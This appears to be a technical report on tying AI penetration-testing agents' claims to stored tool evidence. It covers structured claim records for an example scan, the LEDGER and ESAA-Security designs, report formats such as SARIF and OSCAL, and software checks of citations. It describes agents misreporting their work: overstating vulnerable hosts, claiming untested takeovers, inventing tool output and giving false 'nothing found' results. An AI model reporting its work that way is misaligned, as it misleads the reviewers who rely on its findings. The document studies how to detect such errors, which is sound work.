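They propose recording attempts that a scorer can't evaluate as a separate outcome, UNSCOREABLE, and labeling any part of a test that a time limit cut short as BOUNDED-BY-TIME. They also recommend reserving 5 to 10% of a session's budget for reporting, so that a scan that runs out of time can still list what it did not cover.

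For the ExampleHTTP scan, the harness could store a record like this next to the full output:

```
record        R-017
agent         version-scan, started by coordinator
command       examplescan --version 192.0.2.10-12
tool          examplescan 3.2, limit 5 seconds per host
started       10:02:11
ended         10:02:17
exit status   0
answered      192.0.2.10, 192.0.2.11
not tested    192.0.2.12 (time limit)
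```

Ordinary software can fill in the last two lines by comparing the requested hosts with those that answered. The line about .12 is evidence that the scan did not establish .12's version, and it contradicts any claim that the scan covered all three hosts. If the record omitted .12, a reader couldn't tell whether the scanner had tried it. The recipient can also act on the line, for instance by asking for another scan with a longer limit.

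### Why a long session loses evidence

A complete record on disk doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Noumi and colleagues explain the problem by dividing a session into phases, each of which adds text to the context window. Suppose that phase j adds δⱼ tokens and that the window has room for W tokens after the standing instructions. If the oldest text drops out first, the output of phase i is still there at the end of phase n only if

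δᵢ + δᵢ₊₁ + … + δₙ ≤ W.

At the assumed sizes, the model's context window holds only the six most recent phases in full. That is half the session after 12 phases and a quarter after 24. Doubling the window only doubles the number of phases that fit. Summaries make room for many more phases but leave out details.

Sometimes one phase is too large for the context window, as when an agent reads a big code repository. The agent must then work in batches and carry a summary from each batch to the next. If each summary keeps 85% of the facts it receives, about 52% of the facts from the first batch remain by the fifth batch and 23% by the tenth.

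These figures are calculated rather than measured, and Inspectra doesn't yet use the batching method. The assumption that every fact is equally likely to survive is also doubtful, because a summary of a penetration test would probably keep a working password and drop a timeout on host .12.

A model can also miss or invent evidence while the original tool output is still in its context window. Deng and colleagues gave three models from 2024 the same 50 penetration-testing tasks with different amounts of earlier tool output in the window. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the window was 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80%. Beyond the 40% mark, 31% of the failures involved tool output that the model had invented. Newer models may tolerate much fuller windows.

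### What outside storage can't fix

Evidence stored outside the model cannot drop out of the context window, but the store can hold only what the harness captured. It may also hold an interpretation of the tool output instead of the output itself. Deng and colleagues' agent, PentestGPT v2, keeps a database of hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities. Software fills the database by parsing tool output, so a parsing mistake can persist as a stored fact. Deng and colleagues describe no field for recording that a host did not answer.

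The model also has to read what has been stored. Dos Santos estimates that one graph query returned an attack path in about 54 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the full set of findings and links. The short answer is useful when an agent is choosing its next step, but it leaves out almost all of the findings and links. An agent that writes its final report from such answers can overstate an impact or omit a result, even if the correct output is on disk.

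Noumi and colleagues recommend putting any fact needed at the end in the store and having the agent reread it word for word in every batch. Someone still has to choose those facts, and a model may not recognize which ones will matter. The list of untested hosts is a good candidate because software can compile it from the records without a model's judgment. The harness can then show the model "192.0.2.12: not tested" when it writes the report.

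## How is each claim tied to its evidence?

After the harness stores the ExampleHTTP scan as R-017, the claims in the finding have to cite it. A model usually writes the citations, so someone has to decide how finely the model should split a finding into claims and how precisely each citation should point into the output.

### One finding, several claims

Suppose a report states that "host .10 runs a vulnerable version and an attacker can take it over, so the severity is high." A reader would need different evidence for each part.

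| Part | Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The scan reached 192.0.2.10 | The target and connection in the scan record |
| Version | 192.0.2.10 reported version 2.4.1 | The scanner's line for that host |
| Weakness | Version 2.4.1 has the flaw | The vendor's list of affected versions |
| Impact | An attacker can take over 192.0.2.10 | A record of an authorised test that did so |
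| Severity | The flaw is of high severity on 192.0.2.10 | A rating of the flaw, and facts about how this host uses the software |

If the whole finding has a single link, to R-017, a reader who follows it will find genuine output with the right host and version. The reader may then trust the rest of the finding, although R-017 contains nothing about a takeover. The JumpServer report in Yu and colleagues' experiment also claimed an unproven account takeover. A link to the session in which the model found the suspected flaw would have been correct, but it would have made the takeover look documented.

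Separate claims are also easier to correct. A reviewer can reject the takeover claim and keep the version claim. If an administrator updates host .10 next week, the version claim goes out of date, but the vendor's list is still valid.

Splitting a claim too finely can hide errors. If the version claim were divided into "the scan reached host .10" and "a host reported 2.4.1", both statements would still be true if .11 had reported 2.4.1. A reader could confirm each of them and miss an error about which host is vulnerable. The misplaced credentials in Yu and colleagues' experiment were an error of this type. A workable rule is to split a finding where its parts need different evidence, and to keep together the values that a tool returned together.

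The testers who had a model averaged 15.3 accepted findings, so at five claims per finding, each tester would have needed about 77 citations. But many of those citations would share evidence. For example, one vendor notice covers every host that runs the same software.

### Log file, tool call, record or passage

A citation can point to anything from a whole session down to a few characters. The more precise it is, the less the reader has to search.

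| Citation | Example | What the reader still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Log file | The session log | Find the relevant call among thousands of entries |
| Tool call | Call 17 of the session | Find out whether anyone kept the full output |
| Evidence record | R-017 | Read all the output, perhaps 300 lines for 300 hosts |
| Exact passage | R-017, line 1 | Judge whether the line supports the claim |

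An evidence record is easy to confuse with a tool call. The record R-017 contains the tool's output, while a reference to call 17 only identifies an action, whose output the harness may have shortened or discarded.

A citation to a passage works best when it gives both the passage's position and a quotation. In a scan of 300 hosts, the words "timed out" might appear forty times, so the quotation alone doesn't identify a host. A line number alone becomes wrong if someone saves the output again with an extra heading that moves every line down by one. When a citation includes both, readers can detect an error if the quoted words don't appear at the cited position.

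The model can give the record and line number instead of typing the quotation, and the harness can copy the text from the stored output. The quotation is then genuine even if the model chose the wrong line.

A passage can also be too short. Quoting only "2.4.1" from the first line of the scan would leave out the address, so the quote wouldn't show which host runs that version. Some claims, such as "No other host runs ExampleHTTP", can't be supported by a passage and have to cite the complete output and the list of hosts that answered.

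### The ExampleHTTP finding as a structured record

To judge the version numbers, the agent also needs the vendor's notice. Suppose it downloads the notice and the harness stores it as R-018:

```
ExampleHTTP security notice
Affected: all versions before 2.4.3
Severity: high
```

The finding could then look like this:

```
finding F-01   Known flaw in ExampleHTTP before 2.4.3

C1  observed   192.0.2.10 reported ExampleHTTP 2.4.1.
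               R-017, line 1: "192.0.2.10   ExampleHTTP 2.4.1"

C2  observed   The vendor lists versions before 2.4.3 as affected.
               R-018, line 2: "Affected: all versions before 2.4.3"

C3  inferred   192.0.2.10 runs a version with the flaw.
               from C1 and C2

C4  observed   The vendor rates the flaw as high severity.
               R-018, line 3: "Severity: high"

C5  untested   An attacker can take over 192.0.2.10.
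               no record

C6  observed   192.0.2.11 reported ExampleHTTP 2.4.5.
               R-017, line 2: "192.0.2.11   ExampleHTTP 2.4.5"

C7  inferred   192.0.2.11 runs a version without the flaw.
               from C2 and C6

C8  untested   192.0.2.12 runs a version with the flaw.
               R-017, line 3: "192.0.2.12   timed out"
```

"Observed" means the cited passage contains the claim. "Inferred" means the claim follows from other claims, which the entry lists. "Untested" means no stored output confirms or refutes the claim.

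C5 and C8 have the same label for different reasons. The scanner tried to reach .12 and got no answer, so the report can cite the timeout for C8. It has no output to cite for C5 because nobody attempted a takeover.

The severity claim is narrower than the one in the first table. The vendor rated the flaw in general, and host .10 may have the affected feature switched off. A report that rates this host "high" needs another inferred claim, with evidence of the host's configuration.

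The entries also show which claims to withdraw when one turns out to be wrong. If an administrator proves that .10 still displays an old version number after an update, C3 must be withdrawn, but C1 and C7 can remain.

A corrected version of the model's sentence about "two of the three hosts" can now cite a claim for each statement:

```
One of the three hosts, 192.0.2.10, appears to run a vulnerable
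version (C3). 192.0.2.11 appears to run an unaffected version (C7),
and 192.0.2.12 did not answer (C8). Nobody tested whether an attacker
could take over 192.0.2.10 (C5).
```

The harness stored R-017 and R-018, but the model wrote the claims, chose the lines and assigned the labels. It could have mislabeled C5 as "observed", and the record would have looked just as orderly. That mistake would be easy to find, though, because C5 would be an observed claim with no passage.

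Nie and colleagues conclude from their review that researchers have built security agents that can act but whose behavior can't yet be audited. Two designs from 2026 address this gap. One adds links while a session runs, and the other refuses results that arrive without evidence.

### LEDGER: a graph built around the session

LEDGER (Kim et al., August 2026) runs alongside an ordinary coding agent without changing it, and builds a graph that a reviewer can use to trace a final claim back to the work behind it.

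| Part of the graph | Contents | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Trace records | Messages, tool calls, results and times, with pointers to the original transcript | Ordinary software |
| Evidence nodes | One unit of work, such as a command with its output, or one file | A model |
| Workflow nodes | A phase of the task, such as inspecting, executing or validating | A model |
| Typed links | The relations between these parts | A model |

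The trace records are copies of what happened, and the other three parts are interpretation. When the software doesn't recognise a transcript entry, it notes the gap in a separate coverage record, so a reviewer can see that something is missing. The other three parts have no such safeguard, and Kim and colleagues warn that the model's groups and links may be incomplete, unstable or wrong.

The six types of link are "frames", "uses", "produces", "informs", "checked by" and "supports". In the ExampleHTTP case, the scan produces an output file, which supports the claim that .10 reported version 2.4.1. If someone later inspected the software installed on .10, the graph could show that the version result was checked by that inspection.

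The link between a command and a file deserves more trust than the link between output and a claim. Whether a command produced a file is a factual question, but LEDGER's model infers the answer from the text of the command and its output. It could miss a file if the scanner took the path from a settings file and never printed it. Whether output supports a claim is a judgment about meaning. The model that reported one vulnerable host as two got that judgment wrong, and a second model could make the same mistake when it links the claim to the output.

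A missing link is also ambiguous. If the graph shows no check of C3, the agent may have skipped the check, or LEDGER's model may have missed it. The dashboard therefore includes logs of how the model built the graph. A reviewer who needs these logs has to audit two models, which uses up some of the time the graph was meant to save.

The evidence for LEDGER is two case studies, neither about security. Both used OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned hourly air-quality readings and described the typical daily pattern. Its first script failed because an optional software package was missing. The graph connected the final claim to the tables and plot, and from there to the failed script, the repair and the successful second run.

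The other study is closer to the problem of an overstated finding. In it, an agent added a path-finding function to the NetworkX software library, and the function passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a guard for that case, wrote a test for the guard and ran the tests again. In its final message, the agent reported one passing run. The graph separated the two runs and showed which behavior each had covered. When a scan is reported as "completed successfully", a security reviewer similarly needs to know which hosts it covered.

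Both studies show what a reviewer can do when the graph's links are correct. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the links were wrong, or whether reviewers found errors faster with the graph than with the transcript alone. They propose graphing the same session several times to check whether the links stay the same. They also suggest marking how each link arose and highlighting claims that have no support. Highlighting would be especially useful in security reports, where a reviewer would want to see C5 first.

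### ESAA-Security: evidence before acceptance

LEDGER does not restrict what the working agent writes, whereas in *ESAA-Security* (Dos Santos Filho, March 2026) a result enters the audit only if a fixed program accepts it. *ESAA-Security* applies this design to source code, so the evidence for a finding is usually a piece of code or a configuration setting.

The process has these steps:

1. An agent reserves a task, such as auditing how an application handles logins. It can't submit any work at this stage.
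2. After doing the work, it submits a structured result. Each finding should contain the identifier of a check, a status, a severity, the evidence, a technical explanation and advice on the repair.
3. The fixed program, called the orchestrator, tests the submission against its rules. It rejects a result that has the wrong format, comes from an agent that doesn't hold the task, or rests on an outdated idea of the task's status.
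4. The orchestrator adds accepted results to an append-only log, which permits additions but no changes.
5. It rebuilds the state of the audit from the log and compares hashes to confirm that nothing has diverged.
6. Later tasks turn the accepted findings into a list of vulnerabilities, a risk matrix and a final report.

Finished tasks are not reopened. If someone finds a mistake in one, the correction goes into the log as a new entry, so a reader can see both the original result and the change.

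The audit consists of 95 checks in 16 domains, including authentication, cryptography and secrets handling. The fixed list offers some protection against omissions, because software can detect a missing result without analyzing the security issue itself. The list doesn't help find weaknesses that none of the checks cover.

The rules dos Santos Filho describes cover form, order and permission, so the orchestrator can't check whether evidence supports a finding. In a version of the system for network scans, an agent could submit "192.0.2.12 is vulnerable" with the timeout line as evidence, and the submission would have every required field. He acknowledges that models can still misjudge whether a weakness is exploitable, and that poor checks can lead to "well-governed but substantively weak audits".

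Another weakness of the evidence field is that the agent fills it in. The paper doesn't mention the orchestrator checking quoted lines of code against the repository. Without that check, an invented line in the correct format could enter the log. The check would be simple to add because the code is available and doesn't change during the audit.

ESAA-Security replays its log to confirm that the same entries lead to the same state. Replay doesn't run the checks again, so it wouldn't catch a false finding that the orchestrator had accepted.

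Dos Santos Filho proposes a test of the system but reports no results. The test would use at least two code repositories, one small enough for people to inspect every file the audit produces. It would compare ESAA-Security with an ordinary request to a model to find vulnerabilities, and with a review that uses the same checklist without the surrounding rules. The comparison with the checklist matters more, since any benefit might come entirely from its 95 questions rather than from the log.

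*ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) applied the general design on which ESAA-Security builds to two software projects, a landing page and a clinical dashboard on which agents had completed 31 of 50 tasks. The orchestrator rejected no submissions in either project, which suggests that current models can keep to a strict format but leaves the rejection step untested. The dashboard's log used only 5 types of event, down from 15 in the landing page's log, on the grounds that a reader can infer events such as file writes from the sequence. This saves space, but readers must then infer part of the history that the log would otherwise record.

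An organization could combine the two designs by requiring a citation when the agent submits each claim, then using a graph like LEDGER's to look for relevant work that the agent didn't cite.

### SARIF: precise passages, but one message per result

Most teams already have software that exchanges findings in a standard format. One such format, SARIF, can hold most of the ExampleHTTP record, R-017. SARIF is for the output of static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Plus Errata 01* (2023) defines fields for a tool's command, start and end times, exit code, standard output and error output. It also defines fields for a web request and its response, and for a SHA-256 hash of each file. Each result can include a reference to the tool run that produced it.

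The SARIF field `conversionSources` records where in the original tool's log a converter found a result, by line and column, with a copy of the text. OASIS meant it for developers debugging converters, though it also seems suited to citations. The field must stay empty unless a converter produced the result and the tool wrote an output file for that result alone. The ExampleHTTP scanner wrote one output for all three hosts, so the field can't be used for its results under a strict reading. But the standard's own example applies the rule more loosely, quoting from what appears to be a log of the whole run.

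Attachments suit the purpose better. A SARIF result can have attached files, and each file can have marked regions with an explanation. The result for host .10 could look like this:

```json
{
  "ruleId": "EXAMPLEHTTP-VERSION",
  "kind": "fail",
  "level": "error",
  "message": {
    "text": "192.0.2.10 reported ExampleHTTP 2.4.1, which the vendor lists as affected."
  },
  "provenance": { "invocationIndex": 0 },
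  "attachments": [
    {
      "description": { "text": "Scanner output, record R-017" },
      "location": { "uri": "R-017/stdout.txt" },
      "regions": [
        {
          "startLine": 1,
          "snippet": { "text": "192.0.2.10   ExampleHTTP 2.4.1" },
          "message": { "text": "Version that the host reported" }
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

A second attachment could hold the vendor's notice, with the second line marked. The reader would then have both passages, but the format has no standard way to state that C3 follows from C1 and C2. The `invocationIndex` field holds a single number, so the result can refer to the scan or the download of the notice, but not both.

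SARIF also divides findings differently. OASIS requires separate results for problems that can be fixed separately, such as the same word misspelled in two places. Vulnerable software on two hosts would therefore need two results. Claims about the version and the impact on one host would normally share a result, which has only one message. A developer could add custom fields for the separate claims and their labels, but other programs wouldn't be able to interpret them.

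The host that timed out is also hard to record in SARIF. The value "open" is for a check that ran without reaching an answer, and "notApplicable" is for a check that doesn't apply to the target. Neither quite describes a timeout. If the scan used web requests, a separate flag can record that no response arrived. Leaving the value out is the worst choice because SARIF then treats the result as "fail", so a careless export could report "192.0.2.12 timed out" as a weakness.

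### OSCAL: several observations behind one finding

Assessors use the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), from the US standards agency NIST, to report whether a system meets a set of security requirements, known as controls. According to NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer*, the results contain risks, observations with related evidence, and findings that follow from both. The OSCAL Foundation's *Model Reference Documentation* lists "Related Observation" and "Relevant Evidence" among the model's parts.

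In simplified form, the ExampleHTTP finding might become:

```
observation 1   192.0.2.10 reported ExampleHTTP 2.4.1
                evidence: R-017
observation 2   The vendor lists versions before 2.4.3 as affected
                evidence: R-018
risk            192.0.2.10 runs a version with a known flaw
finding         Control "install security updates": not satisfied
                based on observations 1 and 2
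```

This records the inference that SARIF leaves out. An observation can also support more than one finding. In *Assessment Results*, from the documentation for the compliance-checking tool Lula, one finding rests on three observations, one of which also supports a second finding. The vendor's notice could similarly support the findings about .10 and .11.

OSCAL is weaker at pointing to exact passages. NIST describes how evidence is attached to an observation but mentions no field for a line number or quotation within that evidence. An assessor could write "line 1" in the description, where a person could read it but software couldn't reliably use it.

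| Part of the ExampleHTTP record | SARIF | OSCAL |
|---|---|---|
| The scan itself | A tool run with command, times and exit code | An entry in the assessment log with start and end times |
| Line 1 of R-017 | A marked region in an attachment | Free text |
| C3 follows from C1 and C2 | No standard field | A finding based on two observations |
| Nobody tested for takeover (C5) | Free text, or an "open" result that wrongly implies a test | Free text |
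| .12 timed out (C8) | A flag for a missing web response | An observation in free text |
| Observed, inferred or untested | Custom field | Partly, through the split between observations and findings |

Lula reports each finding as "satisfied" or "not-satisfied". If host .12 had its own finding, neither status would be right, because nobody knows the host's version.

OSCAL results must also belong to an assessment plan, which identifies the system under assessment. An auditor hired to assess a company's network will have a plan, but a volunteer reporting a flaw to an open-source project probably won't, and would have to write one before sending valid results.

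A team that needs both exact passages and inferences could keep its own claim records and export them to whichever format a recipient uses. The export would lose some detail, so it should include the identifiers F-01 and C1 to C8 so that readers can find the full record.

### OCSF and W3C PROV

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives security products a common vocabulary for events. Each event in its class for reported weaknesses records whether someone created, updated or closed the finding, according to Tenzir's *Vulnerability Finding*. Query's *Detection Finding* describes another class, with a field for evidence about the activity that triggered an alert, and Query's *Data Security Finding* describes a third, with a field for the event data as the source sent it.

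The raw data field could carry a full copy of R-017's output, so a recipient wouldn't need access to the tester's storage. But the citation would still be to the whole record, so the recipient of a 300-host scan would have to find the line that supports the claim.

W3C PROV, a general standard for recording where data came from, describes things, activities and those responsible for them. The scan would be an activity that generated the raw output, and the claim would be a thing the model derived from that output. Kim and colleagues count PROV among the systems that capture what happened, and present LEDGER as a layer above those systems for reviewing what they capture.

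A derivation link shows where a claim came from but doesn't establish that the claim is right. The model derived "two of the three hosts are vulnerable" from R-017, and the corrected sentence comes from the same output, so both would have the same link to the scan in PROV.

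## How can software check a citation?

A link between a claim and a scan looks the same whether the claim is right or wrong, so software has to test the citation. An integrity check tests whether the cited record exists, is unaltered and belongs to this claim and this run. A support check assumes the record is genuine and tests whether its output supports the claim. Ordinary software does integrity checks well because they are exact comparisons, but software can do only some support checks reliably because they depend on meaning.

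### Both checks on the ExampleHTTP finding

Claim C1, "192.0.2.10 reported ExampleHTTP 2.4.1", cites line 1 of record R-017. An integrity check of that citation could have five steps:

1. Look up R-017. If it isn't in the store, the model cited a record that doesn't exist.
2. Compute the hash of the stored output and compare it with the hash that the harness saved after the scan. If they differ, the output has changed.
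3. Confirm that R-017 comes from the run that the report describes, and not from last month's scan of the same hosts. The harness has to store a run number for this, which the sample record lacked.
4. Go to line 1 and compare its text with the quotation, character by character.
5. Compare the wording of C1 in the report with the wording that the agent submitted, in case someone edited the sentence later.

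The support check then compares each claim with the output.

| Claim | Support check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C1: .10 reported 2.4.1 | The cited line contains this host and this version | Supported |
| C2: Versions before 2.4.3 are affected | The vendor's notice contains the same limit | Supported |
| C3: .10 runs a version with the flaw | C1 and C2 passed, and 2.4.1 is earlier than 2.4.3 | Follows from C1 and C2 |
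| C4: The vendor rates the flaw as high severity | The notice contains the rating | Supported |
| C5: An attacker can take over .10 | The claim cites no record | Open |
| C6: .11 reported 2.4.5 | The cited line contains this host and this version | Supported |
| C7: .11 runs a version without the flaw | C2 and C6 passed, and 2.4.5 is later than 2.4.3 | Follows from C2 and C6 |
| C8: .12 runs a version with the flaw | The cited line contains a timeout and no version | Open |

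The model's original sentence about "two of the three hosts" could cite R-017 and pass all five integrity steps, but it would fail the support check because a program that counts the affected versions in R-017 would find one, not two.

Even simple checks can fail if a program compares values as plain text. In alphabetical order, "2.4.10" comes before "2.4.3", so a server running 2.4.10 would seem to lack a fix released in 2.4.3. The program must therefore compare version numbers part by part. Similarly, a search for the address "192.0.2.1" would also match "192.0.2.10", so *Epistemic Guard* matches only whole names and addresses.

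A name can appear in the tool output even when the claim about it is wrong. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes agents that gave the wrong file as their answer. The answer looked grounded because the agents had opened that file earlier, which put its name in the trace. A report that attributed .10's flaw to .11 would also pass a name check, because R-017 contains both addresses.

*From Assistant to Agent* (2026), an analysis of why AI penetration-testing systems fail, recommends exact checks on the raw output. A model can help with ambiguous evidence but should not replace those checks.

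### Tool Receipts: comparing claims with signed records

In the design Basu published in March 2026, the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call by combining the receipt's contents with a secret key to produce a short code. The model never has the key, so it can't produce a matching code for a call that didn't happen.

After its reply, the model tags each claim with its class and the receipt that supports it. A checker looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and applies the test for the claim's class.

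| Class of claim | ExampleHTTP example | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | ".10 reported 2.4.1" | Whether the receipt contains the same value |
| Inference | ".10 runs a version with the flaw" | Whether the facts behind it are in the receipt |
| Comparison | ".11 runs a later version than .10" | Whether the comparison is valid |
| External source | "The vendor rates the flaw as high" | Whether the agent fetched that source |
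| Absence | "The scan found no other web server" | Whether the tool returned an empty result |
| Ungrounded | "The owner rarely installs updates" | Nothing; the checker flags the claim |

Basu tested the checker on 1,800 constructed scenarios in four languages. A third were clean, and each of the others contained one inserted error, with 200 examples of each error type.

| Inserted error | Caught |
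|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% |
| False "nothing found" | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | 82.3% |
| Invented source | 78.4% |

The check added less than 15 milliseconds per response and flagged 4% of the clean scenarios. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common and their rates average 87%.

These results probably overstate how well the checker works. Basu made many of the errors by changing a single detail, such as "3 emails" to "5 emails", and acknowledges that real errors may be subtler. The checker also relies on the model's tags. Models followed the tagging instruction 85% to 92% of the time, and an inference is harder to catch when the model tags it as direct tool output.

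There is also a gap in the signature. The paper prints this formula:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

The formula leaves out the number of results and the facts extracted from the output, although according to the text, changing the number would invalidate the signature. With this formula, someone who could edit the receipt for the ExampleHTTP scan could change the number of hosts that answered from two to three without invalidating the signature, and the checker would accept the false count. The software may sign more fields than the printed formula includes. Either way, the signature should cover every field that the checker reads.

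A signature also protects mistakes made before signing. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one agent extracted a user's requirements into a list, ordinary code signed the list, and other agents then had to follow it. The signature exposed every later change to the list. But when the researchers inserted one misleading line before signing, the share of runs ending in a decision that broke the requirements rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with one model and from 16.7% to 97.2% with another. If a parser misread .11's version as 2.4.1, the harness would likewise sign the wrong version.

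### A valid citation and a valid trace that don't belong together

Suppose an agent scans host .10 on Monday, an administrator updates the host, and the agent scans it again on Friday. Friday's scan returns a newer version, but Friday's report mistakenly includes Monday's claim that .10 reported version 2.4.1. The quoted line and Friday's trace are both genuine, so a checker that tests them separately finds nothing wrong.

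*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prevents such mix-ups by tying the claim, its evidence and the trace together. Its record includes a claim anchor, which identifies where in the trace the agent made the claim. The anchor contains the event's number, the text field, the claim's start and end positions in that field, and a hash of the claim. For C1, it might point to the first 38 characters of the answer in event 23. The checker reads those characters and confirms that they match the claim.

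The record also contains a joint hash:

J = SHA-256(L ‖ T ‖ C ‖ A ‖ E ‖ M)

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the parts end to end before hashing them. L is a fixed label, T is the hash of the trace up to the answer, C is the hash of the claim, and A is the anchor. E is the hash of the list of cited passages, and M is the hash of a description of the run and the versions of its sources. Pairing Monday's claim with Friday's trace changes T, so J no longer matches.

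Hu and colleagues altered valid records with 1,280 substitutions of ten kinds, such as exchanging claims, sources or runs. Using the joint record, they detected 1,275 of them (99.6%). They also tested simpler methods on some of the same substitutions.

| Method | Claim transplants caught | Swaps between runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| Trace only | 3.1% | 57.8% |
| Citation and separate trace | 18.0% | 63.3% |
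| Citation and trace with a shared run number | 22.7% | 94.5% |
| Joint record | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Adding a run number is easy and catches most swaps between runs. It does little to catch a claim linked to the wrong evidence from the same run. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one session has many chances to make this mistake.

If an agent using dos Santos's ChainGraph cited the wrong record, the joint hash would cover that citation, and the citation would pass every integrity check. The hash also uses no secret key, so anyone who can rewrite the whole record can compute a new one. Hu and colleagues assume that the software that runs and records the agent is trustworthy.

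### What word matching misses

In another test, Hu and colleagues altered each of 16 valid records in nine ways, for instance by changing a quotation or reordering events. The integrity checks rejected all 144 altered records. The researchers also attached a misleading claim to each of the 16 records, and their simple support rule accepted every claim.

That rule accepts a claim if the cited passage contains it word for word, or contains at least half of its different words. It splits text at punctuation and ignores pieces of one character, so "2.4.1" disappears completely. Applied to line 1 of R-017, "192.0.2.10 ExampleHTTP 2.4.1", the rule gives these results:

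| Claim | Words found in line 1 | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "192.0.2.10 reported ExampleHTTP 2.4.9." | 3 of 4 | Accept | Reject: wrong version |
| "192.0.2.11 reported ExampleHTTP 2.4.1." | 2 of 4 | Accept | Reject: wrong host |
| "192.0.2.10 runs a version with the flaw." | 2 of 7 | Reject | Accept, with the vendor's notice |

A stronger version of the rule also requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage. It rejects the claim if the claim and the passage contain opposites from a fixed list, such as "before" and "after". This version should catch the wrong version and the wrong host, but it would still reject the correct inference because it tests each cited passage separately and can't combine the scanner output with the vendor's notice.

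Hu and colleagues compared several support checks on 384 pairs of claims and passages. Two people labeled each pair without knowing what the checks had decided, and another person settled their disagreements. Four measures describe how well a check did:

- Precision is the share of accepted claims that the passage really supports.
- Recall is the share of supported claims that the check accepts.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.
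- False acceptance is the share of unsupported claims that the check accepts.

The published rates imply that half of the 384 claims were supported.

| Check | Supported claims accepted, of 192 | Unsupported claims accepted, of 192 | False acceptance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid record only | 190 | 180 | 93.8% | 0.676 |
| Word overlap | 170 | 62 | 32.3% | 0.802 |
| Language model as judge | 170 | 23 | 12.0% | 0.883 |
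| Word overlap with the extra rules | 164 | 14 | 7.3% | 0.887 |

Treating a valid record as proof of support would have meant accepting almost every unsupported claim. The model judge and the stronger rule had nearly the same F1, but the rule accepted fewer unsupported claims and took less than a millisecond, while the model took 0.73 seconds.

Most claims in a real report are probably supported, so a check may reject more supported claims than unsupported ones. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unsupported. At the stronger rule's rates, the check would accept about one of those 10 and reject about 22 claims in total, 13 of them supported. Software that deleted every rejected claim would remove those 13 from the report.

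These records were for question answering, not security testing. The altered records came from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and each original claim was the title of the cited document. Scanner output contains more addresses and version numbers and fewer full sentences, so the rates for it could be quite different. The stronger rule's false acceptance rate rose from 7.3% to 9.4% when Hu and colleagues tried kinds of wording it had not been set up for.

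### Claims that nothing is there

Basu's checker accepts an absence claim if the tool returned an empty result. But a result can also be empty because the tool stopped searching too soon. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. One tool searched at most the first million characters of each text, yet printed "Searched the FULL text" when it found nothing. Another returned at most 20 documents and printed "Found 20 document(s)" for a year that had 4,772.

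Jeffries wrote 30 false answers that relied on tool output with hidden limits or unmarked estimates, and gave each answer to three models acting as verifiers. The models accepted the false answers in all 90 checks against that output. When the output included its limits and marked its estimates, they rejected the same answers in all 90 checks.

A verifier's judgment also depends on the question it is asked. Jeffries gave verifiers 46 false answers written by agents, along with the missing facts. The verifiers accepted the answers 61% of the time when asked whether they were supported, but never when asked whether they were correct. Asking about correctness was not enough by itself, because without the missing facts the verifiers accepted the answers 98% of the time.

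For a scan, the missing facts are usually about coverage. Before software accepts the claim "no vulnerable version on this host", it should check in R-017 whether the host answered. The claim fails this check for host .12.

A support check also has to distinguish evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't mention it. In *LLMpedia* (2026), which checked model-written encyclopedia articles, human experts agreed least with the model judge on claims it had labeled "refuted". Often the evidence didn't mention the claim. The system therefore changed "refuted" to "insufficient" whenever the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". The timeout on .12 is likewise insufficient evidence rather than a refutation.

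### Inference and severity

Basu's checker confirms that the facts underlying an inference exist, but not that the conclusion follows from them. A model could write that .10 is safe because .11 runs 2.4.5, and the inference would pass because the fact about .11 is in the receipt.

Software can check a conclusion when an exact rule exists, as it does for version numbers. *TRACER* (2026) ties each sentence of an answer to a passage of tool output and labels the sentence as a quotation, a compression or an inference, which helps show which claims need such a rule. A program can check a quotation by comparing characters and can often check a compression, such as "two hosts answered", by counting, but many inferences need a person to check them.

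Claims about impact are often inferences of this kind. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) warns that a file or timestamp on a phone doesn't by itself establish who used the phone or what they intended. A version number likewise doesn't establish that an attacker could take over host .10.

Severity combines facts with a judgment about how much they matter. Software can check C4, which only repeats the vendor's rating, but a rating for host .10 itself needs more evidence. Some reports give a numerical score based on ratings for factors such as whether an attacker needs a password. Software can recalculate the score, but each rating is a separate claim, and the score is unsupported unless every rating has its own evidence.

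### When one model judges another's citation

Model judges can be accurate. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one annotator identified 46 unsupported claims in search answers. Gemini-3 Flash missed none, GPT-5.2 missed one, but Grok 4.1 Fast missed seven. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared a model judge with two people on 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations. The judge agreed with one person on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%, while the two people agreed with each other on 91.4%. Most disagreements were about whether a quotation supported a claim fully or only partly.

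Results elsewhere are weaker. *GANDR* (2026), a system for legal questions, used a model to check individual claims. The model flagged 87.5% of the claims law-trained annotators questioned, but about a fifth of its flags were on claims the annotators accepted. The model also couldn't check anything the system dropped when splitting an answer into claims. Chen and colleagues had a model and an ordinary program check the same decisions against exact rules. The program caught 78.7% of the violations, and the model caught 59.0%. A program would probably have a similar advantage over a model at comparing version numbers.

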